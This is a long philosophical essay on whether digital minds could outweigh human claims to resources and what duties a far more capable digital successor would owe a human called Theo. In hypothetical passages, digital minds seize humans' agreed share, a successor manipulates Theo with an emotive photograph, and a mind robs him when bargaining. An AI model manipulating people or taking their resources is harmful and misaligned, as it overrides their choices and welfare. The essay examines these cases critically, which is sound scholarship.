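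A utility monster need not be happier than everyone else. Utilitarians would give it resources because it gains a great deal of well-being from each additional unit of food or money, which it could do even while miserable overall.

Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), Chappell suggests that a single being's well-being may have an upper limit. If so, no benefit to one being that starts at a neutral level could outweigh great harms to very many others. But Chappell also imagines a being that starts in massive suffering. Our intuitions may then reverse, since ending enormous agony seems to justify more sacrifice than adding to enormous bliss.

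Parfit also saw that a huge population could have the same effect even if none of the lives in it were extraordinary. Shulman and Bostrom think population size is only one of several ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human.

### Number, cost, speed and intensity

Which of these ways matter depends on what well-being is. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, while preference theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways, which fall into four groups.

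| Group | Route | Possible advantage of digital minds | Theory of well-being needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Reproductive capacity | They can copy themselves quickly | Any |
| Cost | Cost of living | They need no food, housing or medicine | Any |
| Cost | Inexpensive preferences | They could want things that are easy to provide | Preference theories |
| Cost | Mind scale | Some other size of mind may produce more well-being per unit of hardware | Any, if well-being and cost grow at different rates |
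| Speed | Subjective speed | They live through more in each calendar year | Most, if subjective time is the right measure |
| Intensity | Hedonic skew | They could enjoy themselves most of the time, without boredom | Any that counts pleasure |
| Intensity | Hedonic range | They could feel pleasures beyond the reach of human brains | Any that counts pleasure |
| Intensity | Preference strength | They could want things more strongly than humans can | Preference theories |
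| Intensity | Objective goods | They could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements | Objective list theories |

Preferences that take few resources to satisfy are the easiest to build into a digital mind. Engineers could create a mind whose main desire was that at least fourteen stars exist. Some preference theorists would not count such a desire toward well-being, just as they would not count an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But digital minds could also want love and knowledge, as humans do, and find them in virtual reality using few resources.

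Shulman and Bostrom use evolution to argue that a wider hedonic range is possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers could correct the imbalance. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for Arb Research, Mathers doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs between minds, partly because it is hard to say what would make one being's pleasure more intense than another's. A reader replied that one could copy a human brain and change it step by step, making its experiences more intense each time. The engineers could do roughly this to Mara's successor, though it might be impossible to say how much more intense its pleasures had become.

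Comparing the strength of preferences raises a similar problem in the standard mathematics of choice. If a function *u* represents what someone would choose, so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Multiplying all the successor's utilities by 1,000 changes none of its choices, so larger utilities do not show that it wants anything more strongly than Theo does. We could put everyone's preferences on a common scale and give each being equal weight, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person.

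Mind scale is the most speculative route. If well-being grows more slowly than construction cost as minds get larger, a fixed budget produces the most well-being when spent on many tiny minds; if it grows faster, the budget is better spent on a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. They also point out that much of the human brain processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

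Most of these routes are possibilities rather than forecasts. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey estimated that, ten years after the first digital mind, minds with over 1,000 times human welfare capacity would account for only 7.5 per cent of digital minds' welfare.

### What a month of human life would buy

As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The digital minds would then get a total of 120 months of life from the energy that gives a human one month. Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to maintain, apart from the falling cost of computer hardware.

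If the ten minds ran at 1,000 times human speed without using extra energy, they would have 120,000 subjective months between them. But Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's view that, up to speeds well above the human level, running a mind twice as fast would take nearly twice as much hardware. If energy use rises in the same proportion, the minds would use up their supply 1,000 times sooner.

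| Use of the energy that sustains one human for a month | Subjective mind-months | Calendar mind-months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minds at human speed | 120 | 120 |
| Ten minds at 1,000 times human speed, with no extra energy | 120,000 | 120 |
| Ten minds at 1,000 times human speed, with energy use rising in proportion | 120 | 0.12 |

On the more realistic assumption in the last row, speed does not increase the amount of life the energy supports. Measured in calendar time, the digital minds would get less life from it than Theo. But speed lets a single mind take the whole benefit. Running alone, the successor would use Theo's month of energy in less than four days and live through ten years in that time.

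This matters to anyone who accepts Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, there is no moral reason to create nine more minds, however few resources they would need. But the successor already exists, and ten more years could benefit it as much as they would benefit anyone else.

### Subjective time as a measure of benefit

Because the columns differ by a factor of 1,000, it matters whether a benefit is measured in subjective or objective time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate, but do not argue for, a principle that would use subjective time. They ask whose pain is more urgent if a fast AI and a human are both suffering. If the AI runs at 1,000 times human speed, each second of delay means about 17 more subjective minutes of pain for it. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that running a computation in half the time produces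 the same quantity and quality of experience. A report on animals' experience of time by the research organisation Rethink Priorities argues that differences in subjective time matter on most plausible theories of welfare, because most of those theories take into account how experiences are for the subject.

Mogensen (2023) argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that how long an experience feels does not plausibly determine how good or bad it is, on any known account of subjective duration. He discusses two accounts in his summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. On the first, an event feels longer when more conscious thought accompanies it. But it is hard to see why a headache should be worse just because someone thinks faster during it. On the second, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it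 contains more of them. More frames might mean more moments of pain in each second, but then the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, not because it felt longer.

Defenders of subjective time often argue that because a simulated person cannot tell how fast the computer is running, the speed makes no difference to how bad her pain is. Mogensen replies by comparing two continuous pains that feel exactly alike at every instant, one lasting one second and the other two. Each instant of the shorter pain can be paired with an instant of the longer one, so the pains are indistinguishable in that sense, but the longer one is surely worse.

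A reader of the summary pointed out that slowing a processor's clock usually leaves each step unchanged and only lengthens the wait between steps. If nothing happens in the successor's mind during the wait, the extra time seems no more important than time under anaesthetic. But nobody knows whether experience would stop between steps.

Mogensen's argument also concerns sensations, but much of what makes a life good is not a sensation. If the successor finishes its history of Mara's family in nine hours instead of a year, it has still written the book. So on a preference theory or an objective list theory, it can get about a year's worth of some goods from those nine hours, even if Mogensen is right about pain.

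### Equal stipends, equal votes and freedom to reproduce

People who aren't utilitarians can also worry about Theo's share. Imagine a town of 1,000 humans who have lost their jobs to AI, with a public budget that provides each of them with a bare living. The town also gives every resident an equal stipend and an equal vote, and lets everyone have as many children as they like. Now a digital mind that wants as large a family as possible moves in and copies itself. Its copies share this wish, so they copy themselves too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that this kind of population could double in minutes or hours. If it doubles every hour, the town will have more than 119,000 digital residents within 17 hours.

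With 120,000 residents, each stipend would be 1/120 of what a human needs. At Shulman and Bostrom's ratio, this would support a digital mind for a month but a human for only six hours. The humans could not change this by voting, because the newcomers would outnumber them 119 to one and could decide how to tax people and what property they may own. This could happen even if no digital resident were a super-beneficiary.

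Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal stipends. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who are not disabled. The town could similarly give each human 120 times as much as each digital mind. This seems right, but supporting everyone according to need would still cost almost twice the town's budget, and an hour later the digital population would have doubled again.

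The town therefore has to limit reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits need not be unfair to digital minds, because we would accept them for ourselves in the same situation. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably require parents to deposit enough money to support each child, or issue a fixed number of permits.

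### What might protect Theo's share

Nozick thought that people's rights limit what others may do to them to increase total well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his libertarianism as combining natural rights with acquired rights to property. On this view, if Theo owns his house, the state may not give it to the successor just because the successor would enjoy it more. But Theo's property rights give him no claim to state aid or unowned resources, and he may need both if competition from digital minds drives wages below what a human can live on.

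Another possible limit is that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. This would strengthen a poor Theo's claim against a rich and happy successor, but only to a degree. If each benefit to him counted ten times as much, a successor's advantage of 120 to one would fall to 12 to one. Digital minds are also not always better off. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase outdated minds and reuse their hardware. A mind that has an adult's understanding but faces deletion after three days might be much worse off than Theo, and so have the stronger claim to more life.

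Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one being outweighing a human from many beings doing so together. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being that uses resources very efficiently, but the first route they list is rapid reproduction, which only makes digital minds more numerous. The difference matters if we doubt that small benefits to many can outweigh a large loss to one. The energy for Theo's month could give ten minds a year of life each or 3,600 minds a day each, for a total of 120 mind-months either way. Each of the ten would gain more life than Theo lost, so his claim looks weak even if we compare people one at a time. But none of the 3,600 would gain nearly as much as he lost, so someone who refuses to add up their gains could favor Theo.

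### Dividing resources 99.99 to 0.01

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a future with digital super-beneficiaries. Under policy A, humans get everything. Under policy B, super-beneficiaries do. Under policy C, super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, policy C is about 99.99 per cent as good as policy B. For ordinary humans, they think policy C may be at least 90 per cent as good as policy A, because digital minds could create so much wealth.

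Each side therefore has reason to agree to a compromise beforehand. If both would otherwise fight for everything with an even chance of winning, each could expect only half of what it wants. Humans would need more than a 90 per cent chance of winning to prefer the fight, and the other side more than a 99.99 per cent chance. The compromise also appeals to people who are unsure which side is morally right.

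The figure of 90 per cent is doubtful, however. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom do not spell out their argument for it, which presumably relies on extra wealth mattering much less to people who are already rich. Suppose wealth grows a millionfold and each tenfold increase improves human life by the same amount. Policy A would bring humans six such improvements and policy C only two. At this rate, policy C would bring 90 per cent as much improvement as policy A only if wealth grew by a factor of 10 to the power of 40. The claim is more plausible if there is a limit to how good a human life can be. Shulman and Bostrom also mention more generous minimum shares, and say a plausible case could be made for leaving present-day humanity in control of, for example, 10 per cent of all accessible resources.

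Keeping the agreement would be harder than making it. Once digital minds are far more numerous and capable than humans, they could take the 0.01 per cent left to humans. Utilitarians among them would no longer have a reason to compromise, because there would be no risk of humans getting everything. The humans' share would also produce more well-being if digital minds had it. Most of these minds would not have existed when the two sides made the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom reply that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, but acknowledge that it may be wrong to design minds to consent.

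Bostrom and Shulman also propose "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Two parties that distrust each other could build one together, but the more capable party might hide a flaw in it. To prevent this, the less capable party could design the bot and let the other inspect it. Theo's side, as the less capable party, would then have to build a bot that could make the successor keep the agreement.

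## Duties that rest on what the weaker being is

If the successor could break any treaty with Theo without penalty, his safety would depend on whether it had another reason to spare him. Some moral theories find that reason in Theo's own capacities to suffer, to act for reasons, and to ask others to justify what they do to him. He keeps these capacities when a far more capable mind comes along, so on these theories the successor's superiority does not cancel its duties to him.

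### Equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer bases duties on the capacity to suffer. His argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979) applies to Theo as follows.

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. A moral agent must give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it.
3. Theo can suffer.
4. So the successor must give Theo's suffering the same weight as equal suffering of its own.

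In a doctoral thesis, Ross (2020) reports Singer's view that human beings are for the most part not equal. Singer thinks that if equality depended on a property all humans share, that property would have to be so basic that many animals had it too. He therefore treats equality as a rule about weighing interests, which applies to people whether or not they are equally intelligent.

The rule does not require equal treatment. Singer imagines finding two earthquake victims when he has only two doses of morphine. One victim is in agony from a crushed leg, and the other is in slight pain from a gashed thigh. He would give both doses to the first, because her second dose would relieve more pain than the other victim's first.

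The main difficulty for Theo is that a super-beneficiary could have the stronger claim in almost every conflict of this kind, including those where his life is at stake. Sparrow notes that utilitarians have partly preserved the distinction between persons and many animals by pointing to higher-order desires, especially the desire to go on existing. Theo has that desire, but the successor may also have a project that needs another ten thousand subjective years, and its death would then frustrate more desire than his would.

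The protection of equal consideration is still worth having, because the strong often harm the weak for very little. McMahan points out that people in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long suffering, for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without. Equal consideration would forbid the successor to harm Theo for such a small gain. The successor could not, for example, knock down his house just to think slightly faster, unless a great many other minds also gained.

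### Respect for rational nature

Immanuel Kant rejected this kind of exchange. He held that persons have a dignity and not a price, so nothing can replace them as an equivalent. In 1755 he had speculated that the inhabitants of the outer planets might see Newton as we see an ape. Yet in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he argued that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and made no exception for superior minds. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, has reconstructed his argument roughly as follows.

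1. When a rational agent chooses an end, it treats the end as worth pursuing because it has chosen it.
2. It therefore treats its own rational nature, its power to choose ends for reasons, as an end in itself.
3. What has this value is rational nature as such, wherever it occurs.
4. Theo has a rational nature.
5. So the agent must treat Theo as an end in himself, and never merely as a means.

If the successor thinks its history of Mara's family is worth finishing, it has to recognise that Theo's vegetable garden matters for the same kind of reason. It must not trick him into giving up the garden, even if a thousand other minds would benefit.

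Step 3 is the most doubtful. The successor might grant that its own rational nature is valuable to it but deny that this gives Theo's rational nature any claim on it. People love their own brothers without thinking that everybody else must love them too. Korsgaard has answered that reasons are public, as words are. If Theo tells the successor to stop hurting him, and it understands him, it has heard a reason and not just a noise. Many philosophers think this argument skips a step, because one can understand somebody's reason without giving it any weight.

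The successor might also say that it values itself for an understanding that no human has. This reply is weaker, because the successor understood no more than Mara did on its first day. Using it as a mere tool would already have been wrong then, so its later understanding cannot be what made that wrong.

Dean, in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, agrees that we should respect all persons, or all but the most despicable, but denies that the duty must rest on a capacity they share. A consequentialist, for example, might think that universal respect produces the best outcomes. The basis for the duty may not matter much among humans, but it matters a great deal to Theo, because the successor might calculate that respecting him would not produce the best outcome.

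### Whether Theo's thinking would count as reasoning

Step 4 of the Kantian argument assumes that the successor would recognise Theo as rational. Sparrow doubts this. He suggests that beings who communicate through direct neural links might struggle to find any coherent moral claims in human speech, which is a more serious obstacle than a fast mind's impatience with a slow one.

But someone who finds a piece of reasoning easy can still recognise it as reasoning. A mathematician watching a child add seven and five on her fingers already knows the answer, but can still see that the child is adding and notice if she skips a finger. Similarly, suppose Theo refuses to sell his house because he believes the river has never reached his street, then reconsiders when the successor shows him the record of an old flood. The successor can see that he has changed a belief because of evidence and a plan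 because of the belief. A clockwork toy also changes direction when it meets a wall, but it has no beliefs that evidence could change.

A mind that could follow every neuron in Theo's head might say it had seen only one event causing another. A still larger mind might say the same after watching the successor think, but the successor does not conclude that its own reasoning is not real. A chess computer's move can be explained by the electricity in its circuits and also by the threat to the queen, and the first explanation does not make the second false.

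A superior mind that heard only noise in Theo's speech would therefore be mistaken. Mara's successor would find it hard to make that mistake honestly, because it remembers talking the way he does.

### Principles that Theo could not reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon bases duties on what we can justify to one another. He holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. Whether someone could reasonably reject a principle depends on how their objections to it compare with the objections others would have to the alternatives. The argument for Theo has four steps.

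1. A moral agent must be able to justify what it does to any being that can assess reasons.
2. Theo can assess reasons.
3. He could reasonably reject a principle that let more capable minds harm him whenever their gains added up to more than his loss.
4. So the successor may not harm him on the strength of that principle.

Step 3 depends on comparing objections one person at a time. In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a TV station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do it, however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's. Likewise, if cutting off Theo's heating in January gave 100,000 digital minds a slightly better afternoon, none of them could object to leaving it on as strongly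 as he could object to losing it.

Scanlon's method gives Theo less protection against a single enormous mind. If the successor would lose ten thousand subjective years by leaving him his house, its objection may be stronger than his. Scanlon counts more than losses of well-being, so Theo can also object to living at the disposal of whoever has the most to gain. It is hard to weigh this objection against the loss of ten thousand years, and Scanlon offers no scale for doing so.

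Which principles someone can reasonably reject also depends on what they are like. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss Christopher Grau's suggestion that AIs which are easy to duplicate might have a less vivid sense of the boundaries of the self, and might be better suited to an ethics that readily sacrifices one of them for another. Copies that merge every evening might have little objection to a principle that let one take another's hardware during the day. Theo would have a very strong objection, because he has a single body and cannot merge with anyone. A successor that treated him exactly as it treated its own copies could therefore wrong him badly, even without favouring itself.

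The three theories protect Theo to different degrees.

| Ground of the duty | Why it covers Theo | May others sacrifice him for one very large gain? | May they sacrifice him for many tiny gains? | May they manage him for his own good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration of interests | He can suffer | Yes | Yes, if the total is large enough | Yes, if it serves his interests best |
| Respect for rational nature | He can choose ends for reasons | No | No | No |
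| Justification to each person | He can assess reasons | Disputed | No | Only on principles he could not reasonably reject |

### Reasoning with Theo and managing him

The last column of the table is more about control than harm. Suppose Theo's street will probably flood within ten years, and he is still reluctant to move. The successor has a detailed model of him and calculates that he is 40 per cent likely to sell his house if it sets out the evidence honestly. If it sends him a photograph of his childhood home when he is tired on a wet Tuesday, he will almost certainly sell and move back there, so the photograph is more likely to keep him safe.

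The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of respect explains what is wrong with sending the photograph. Language lets people influence one another by offering reasons. On Pettit's account, to respect someone is to be robustly committed to offering them reasons for what they believe and intend, and not to produce those beliefs and intentions by whatever means work. The photograph gives Theo no reason to think his street will flood.

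Adults manage small children and animals. A parent hides medicine in jam, and an owner distracts a dog with a biscuit while the vet gives an injection. Such care can be loving and expensive. A mind that thought it owed Theo nothing more could feed him, house him and keep him cheerful all his life without giving him any say in it. Singer can object that Theo has an interest in deciding for himself, but Theo's other interests could outweigh it.

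A difference in knowledge is not usually enough to justify this kind of control, even if the successor understands Theo's welfare better than a parent understands a child's. An oncologist knows far more about cancer than Theo, but still needs his consent to operate. Parents may overrule a five-year-old because she cannot yet weigh the relevant reasons, and they should do so less as she learns. Theo can already weigh the evidence about the river. He will also never grow up to be the successor's equal, so its management of him would have no natural end.

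### Whether a mind that can predict Theo could respect him

Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect is a more demanding standard. He thinks that once people have the basic capacities of an agent, we should treat them as opaque and not grade how well each of them reasons. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), he stresses that this does not mean denying that people's abilities differ. On his view, there are moral reasons to base their status only on their having crossed the threshold (a range property, as described in the discussion of moral status).

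Christopher Nathan objected that Carter's account rules out many of the ordinary judgements people make about one another's abilities. Carter replied in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) by distinguishing two versions of the requirement. On the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. On the second, individuals owe it too, but only for one another's basic capacities as agents, while the state must also refrain from judging some further capacities. On this second version, the successor may tell Theo that he plays chess badly, but may not conclude that he is too poor a reasoner to run his own life. If it administers the town's benefits, it may also have to refrain from paying him in food vouchers on the grounds that he is bad with money.

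A mind that can predict Theo in detail can still treat him as opaque if doing so depends on how one uses knowledge about a person rather than on lacking it. Bennett's *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect* reports that Carter calls it "evaluative abstinence", which suggests that it does depend on use. An election official may know that a voter is a fool and still give him the same ballot paper as everyone else. Likewise, the successor can know how Theo will decide and still leave the decision to him.

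The successor could also choose to know less about Theo. Predicting him in detail takes computing power, so the successor has to decide to do it, whereas a person can hardly help noticing a friend's bad mood. If the successor's model of Theo were detailed enough, it might itself be an emulation of him, with its own moral claims, and the successor would have made it without asking him.

Bennett argues that coercive interventions in offenders' brains fail to show the respect Carter describes. If that is right about offenders, it would surely be wrong to adjust Theo's brain to make him less attached to his house. Such an adjustment goes well beyond predicting him, because it bypasses his judgement altogether.

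Honest persuasion is difficult to judge because a perfect predictor knows which true sentences, in which order, will make Theo agree, so it could use even the evidence about the flood to manipulate him. Pettit's word "robustly" helps here, because the answer depends on what the successor would do if it expected the evidence to fail. If it would then send the photograph, honesty is only one of its techniques, but if it would accept his refusal, it is reasoning with him, even though it knows how the conversation will end. When the evidence is going to work, Theo can't tell from the conversation which of these is happening, because it would be the same in both cases.

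Carter's account also leaves Theo with a political worry. Carter holds that society does, and should, construct a person's status. If digital minds came to run society, they could move the threshold. Carter can say that they shouldn't, but he needs reasons that would persuade beings who are in no danger of falling below the new threshold.

### The analogy with cognitive disability

Most humans already believe that they owe equal status to people whose capacities are far below their own, which suggests a consistency argument.

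1. Some humans have such severe cognitive disabilities that their psychological capacities are no higher than those of some animals.
2. More capable humans owe them equal moral status all the same.
3. So even a very large difference in capacity does not by itself justify a difference in status.
4. The successor's advantage over Theo is a difference in capacity.
5. So it does not by itself justify a difference in status, and the successor owes Theo equal status.

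McMahan's challenge is to explain step 2. He says most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human adult. Nobody proposes killing a human whose capacities are lower than the chimpanzee's, even to save several people. These humans never had higher capacities and have no potential to develop them, so the explanations we might give for babies or people with dementia don't apply. He thinks nobody has yet reconciled the two beliefs.

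McMahan also points out that if severely disabled people have the same status as Theo, and Theo has the same status as a mind that exceeds him in psychological capacity by more than he exceeds a chimpanzee, then that mind has no higher status than severely disabled people. Yet the psychological distance between the two is more than twice the distance between Theo and the chimpanzee. This would be unsurprising if status did not depend on psychological capacity, but McMahan then asks what else could give humans more protection than animals.

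Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that our moral status rests on our being human. In *The Moral Significance of Being Human*, she observes that philosophers often replace "human" with "person" and look for some intrinsic property that earns moral status. As Martinič explains her view, species membership alone makes someone a moral equal, and Kittay supports this by comparing humanity to a family. A daughter who cannot speak is as much a daughter as her sister who is a judge, and their parents would be wrong to test the girls' reasoning to find out how much each of them mattered.

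In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), McMahan rejects species membership as a basis for higher status. He defends moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not its group. He argues against the idea that all humans share a rational nature, even those who can never reason, and against appeals to a form of life that only humans fully share. In his later essay he adds that most people with secular views think a pregnant woman may sometimes end the life of a conscious foetus. A foetus is as human as anyone, so being human cannot be all that makes people inviolable.

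*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* treats the dispute as one between deeply held convictions about who must belong to the core community of equals, and says it is futile to try to prove either side right. Some philosophers go further and treat the equality of disabled humans as more certain than any theory that conflicts with it. They borrow this approach from G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had hands than of any argument to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others refuse to exempt such convictions from criticism, and that Singer gives them no special authority at all. This matters for Theo because a conviction helps him only if the stronger party shares it. The successor presumably began with Mara's convictions, but the newly built mind might have quite different ones.

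### Whether Kittay's reply reaches beyond the species

Kittay's reply is the best defence of step 2, but it makes step 3 harder to use. If severely disabled people have equal status because they are human, it follows only that differences in capacity do not matter among humans. The biologically enhanced Mara would still belong to the human family, at least until she had changed so much that biologists classed her as another species. The successor has no genes and belongs to no biological species, so on a strict reading she and Theo are no longer relatives in Kittay's sense. Digital minds might even form their own family and owe their equal concern to one another.

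One could define family more loosely, since an adopted child is fully her parents' child even though she shares no recent ancestry with them. The successor is part of a set of relationships that began with a human mother, so it would be natural to count it as family too. This broader definition doesn't help Theo when he meets the newly built mind, which has no human relatives.

The family analogy also has trouble explaining what outsiders owe to humans. People owe more to their own children than to strangers, but they still may not kill strangers. Suppose a visitor from another planet killed Kittay's daughter for her organs. Most of us would think the visitor had wronged her terribly, even though it was not part of the human family. If so, something about her gives her a claim on beings outside that family, and the same thing would probably give Theo a claim on the newly built mind. Her ability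 to suffer and enjoy her life may be enough. But many animals have that ability too, so this argument for protecting Theo also makes it harder to defend what humans do to animals.

### The analogy with animals

Suppose Theo is eating roast lamb during one of the weekly calls. He thinks a good dinner justifies killing the lamb because a lamb understands so little, and the successor could apply the same principle to Theo.

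1. A being may kill another for a modest benefit if it is far superior in psychological capacity.
2. The successor is far superior to Theo in psychological capacity.
3. So the successor may kill Theo for a modest benefit.

The fact that people act on the first step every day doesn't justify it, because they could be wrong to do so. Unless Theo is entitled to his dinner, his eating it isn't evidence of a permission.

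Theo can keep the lamb and still reject the first step. Kant thought we have duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. Theo can reason and the lamb cannot, so he can consistently claim protection he denies to it. But he then has to show that reasoning is a better basis for protection than some ability only the successor has, and not just a standard he happens to meet.

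Few people would accept that a more intelligent being's claims override their own if they were the ones at risk. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay on superhuman moral standing imagines a mutation that makes cows brilliant inventors who plot to eat us as we now eat them. The reader doubts that we would feel any obligation to spare them, and concludes that humans may also destroy an artificial mind that threatens them. The cows could reasonably object that humans had been killing them first. Even if self-defence justified killing them, it could do so whatever their moral status, so the case does not show that they count for less than we do.

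Theo could instead give up both the principle and the lamb. Korsgaard argues for this in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), where she revises the Kantian argument. She thinks that when people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth having simply because it is good for them. Many of these goods, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, matter to them as creatures for whom life can go well or badly, and not only as reasoners. To be consistent, they must then treat the good of every such creature as mattering. A lamb is therefore an end in itself, although it cannot help make moral laws or have duties under them.

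She also rejects the ranking on which the first step depends, because she thinks that whatever is important must be important to someone. If the successor claimed that its life was more important than Theo's, he could ask to whom. However much the successor's life matters to it, Theo's life matters to him, and there is no further point of view from which one of them simply matters more. For the same reason, she doubts that we can add up what is good for different creatures, since the total may not be good for anyone. Theo can therefore answer the super-beneficiaries in a way that Singer's principle does not provide.

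Korsgaard's view makes it harder to explain why a rescuer should save a child before a mouse. Korsgaard could say that the child has more to lose, but she would have to measure that loss by what life is like for each of them. The successor could claim to have more to lose than Theo by the same measure. A rescuer with room for only one might then have a reason to choose the successor, but she would still have no reason to think that the successor may eat Theo.

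## Duties that rest on mutual advantage, role reversal or shared history

A mind that cared nothing for Theo's suffering or his reasons might still treat him fairly because it gained by doing so. Two shopkeepers who dislike each other can do business honestly for years. Some philosophers think that justice consists of such arrangements, which benefit everyone involved. These theories work well among people of roughly equal power, but the power of Theo and a digital mind would be very unequal.

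### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They would have no rights against us and would keep their belongings only as long as we let them.

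This follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. People adopt rules about property and promises because everyone is better off with them. If goods were unlimited, or so scarce that people were starving, the rules would serve no purpose and lapse. He thought a rule against robbing creatures that can't fight back would be equally useless to the people it restrained. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) writes that such creatures can be victims of inhumanity but not of injustice.

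If digital minds become the stronger party, Theo is one of Hume's creatures. The successor no longer owes him 40,000 dollars as a matter of justice, because Hume bases the duty to keep contracts on the same usefulness. It might still pay him out of kindness, but he would have no grounds for complaint if the payments stopped halfway.

Hume also imagined humans who could each survive and reproduce alone and had no dealings with one another. He thought they would be incapable of justice. A digital mind that owns a power station and can copy itself comes close to this, though it still lives alongside others. Hume also thought treaties bind nations less strictly than promises bind individuals, because nations can survive without one another. On his account, a digital society's obligations to humans might gradually weaken as it needed them less.

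Theo would then have to rely on humanity, which in Hume's sense is a disinterested preference for the happiness of others. Zagorac argues that this sentiment gives the weak too little protection, because people can feel for everyone but tend to act only for those close to them. Hume himself gives an example that supports her, saying that Europeans who thought themselves far superior to Native Americans threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The belief that Theo is inferior could therefore weaken the sentiment meant to protect him.

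Hume also treats humanity as part of human nature. An accurate emulation of Mara would inherit it from her, but a newly built mind would have it only if its makers put it there. Hibbard proposes requiring makers to do this in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He describes ethics as a social contract that has gradually moved towards equality, and fears that intelligent machines will reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. He argues that we have to accept the competitive motives humans evolved with but can regulate the motives we design. Such regulation might make the newly built mind safer for Theo than the successor, whose motives came from Mara.

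### What a bargainer would gain from Theo

David Gauthier developed the most exact modern version of justice as mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that rational agents who care only about their own goals would accept moral limits on how they pursue them, because each would do better by cooperating. The parties begin with what each would have without the other and bargain over the gain from cooperation. Gauthier measures each party's concession as a fraction of the most it could have claimed, and the rational bargain makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. If two parties can divide a gain in any way they like, each can claim all of it, so each gives up half.

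Suppose a digital mind has 1,000 units of whatever it wants, and Theo has 1. Cooperating would add 0.5 units to their combined total. The mind could instead seize Theo's unit, though the effort would use up 0.1 of its own units.

| What the mind does | The mind ends with | Theo ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Theo alone | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cooperates and splits the gain equally | 1,000.25 | 1.25 |
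| Cooperates and keeps the whole gain | 1,000.5 | 1 |
| Seizes Theo's unit | 1,000.9 | 0 |

The mind does better by robbing Theo than by cooperating with him, even if he lets it keep the whole gain from cooperation. So if duties depend on mutual advantage, the mind has no duty to leave him what he has.

1. An agent has a duty to restrain itself towards someone only if it does better under an agreement with them than without one.
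2. Without an agreement, the mind can get 1,000.9 units.
3. No agreement that leaves Theo his original unit gives the mind more than 1,000.5.
4. So the mind has no duty to leave Theo his unit.

The two might still reach an agreement, but only on terms that resemble a protection racket. If the talks fail, the mind will have 1,000.9 and Theo will have nothing. Cooperation would produce 1,001.5, which leaves 0.6 to bargain over. An equal split of that surplus would give the mind 1,001.2 and Theo 0.3, so it would be rational for Theo to give up 70 per cent of what he owned.

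Gauthier rules this out with a proviso adapted from Locke, which says, roughly, that no one may improve their position by making others worse off than they would have been without that person. Theo would therefore start from 1, not 0. To explain why rational agents would accept the proviso, Gauthier tells a story about masters who offer to give up the whip if their slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Once free, the slaves have no reason to keep to terms that only the whip had secured. People comply willingly with a bargain only if it did not begin with coercion. But the digital mind can coerce Theo for 0.1 units, so it does not need his willing compliance, and Gauthier's story gives it no reason to accept the proviso.

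Gauthier accepted a similar consequence himself. He said that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit.

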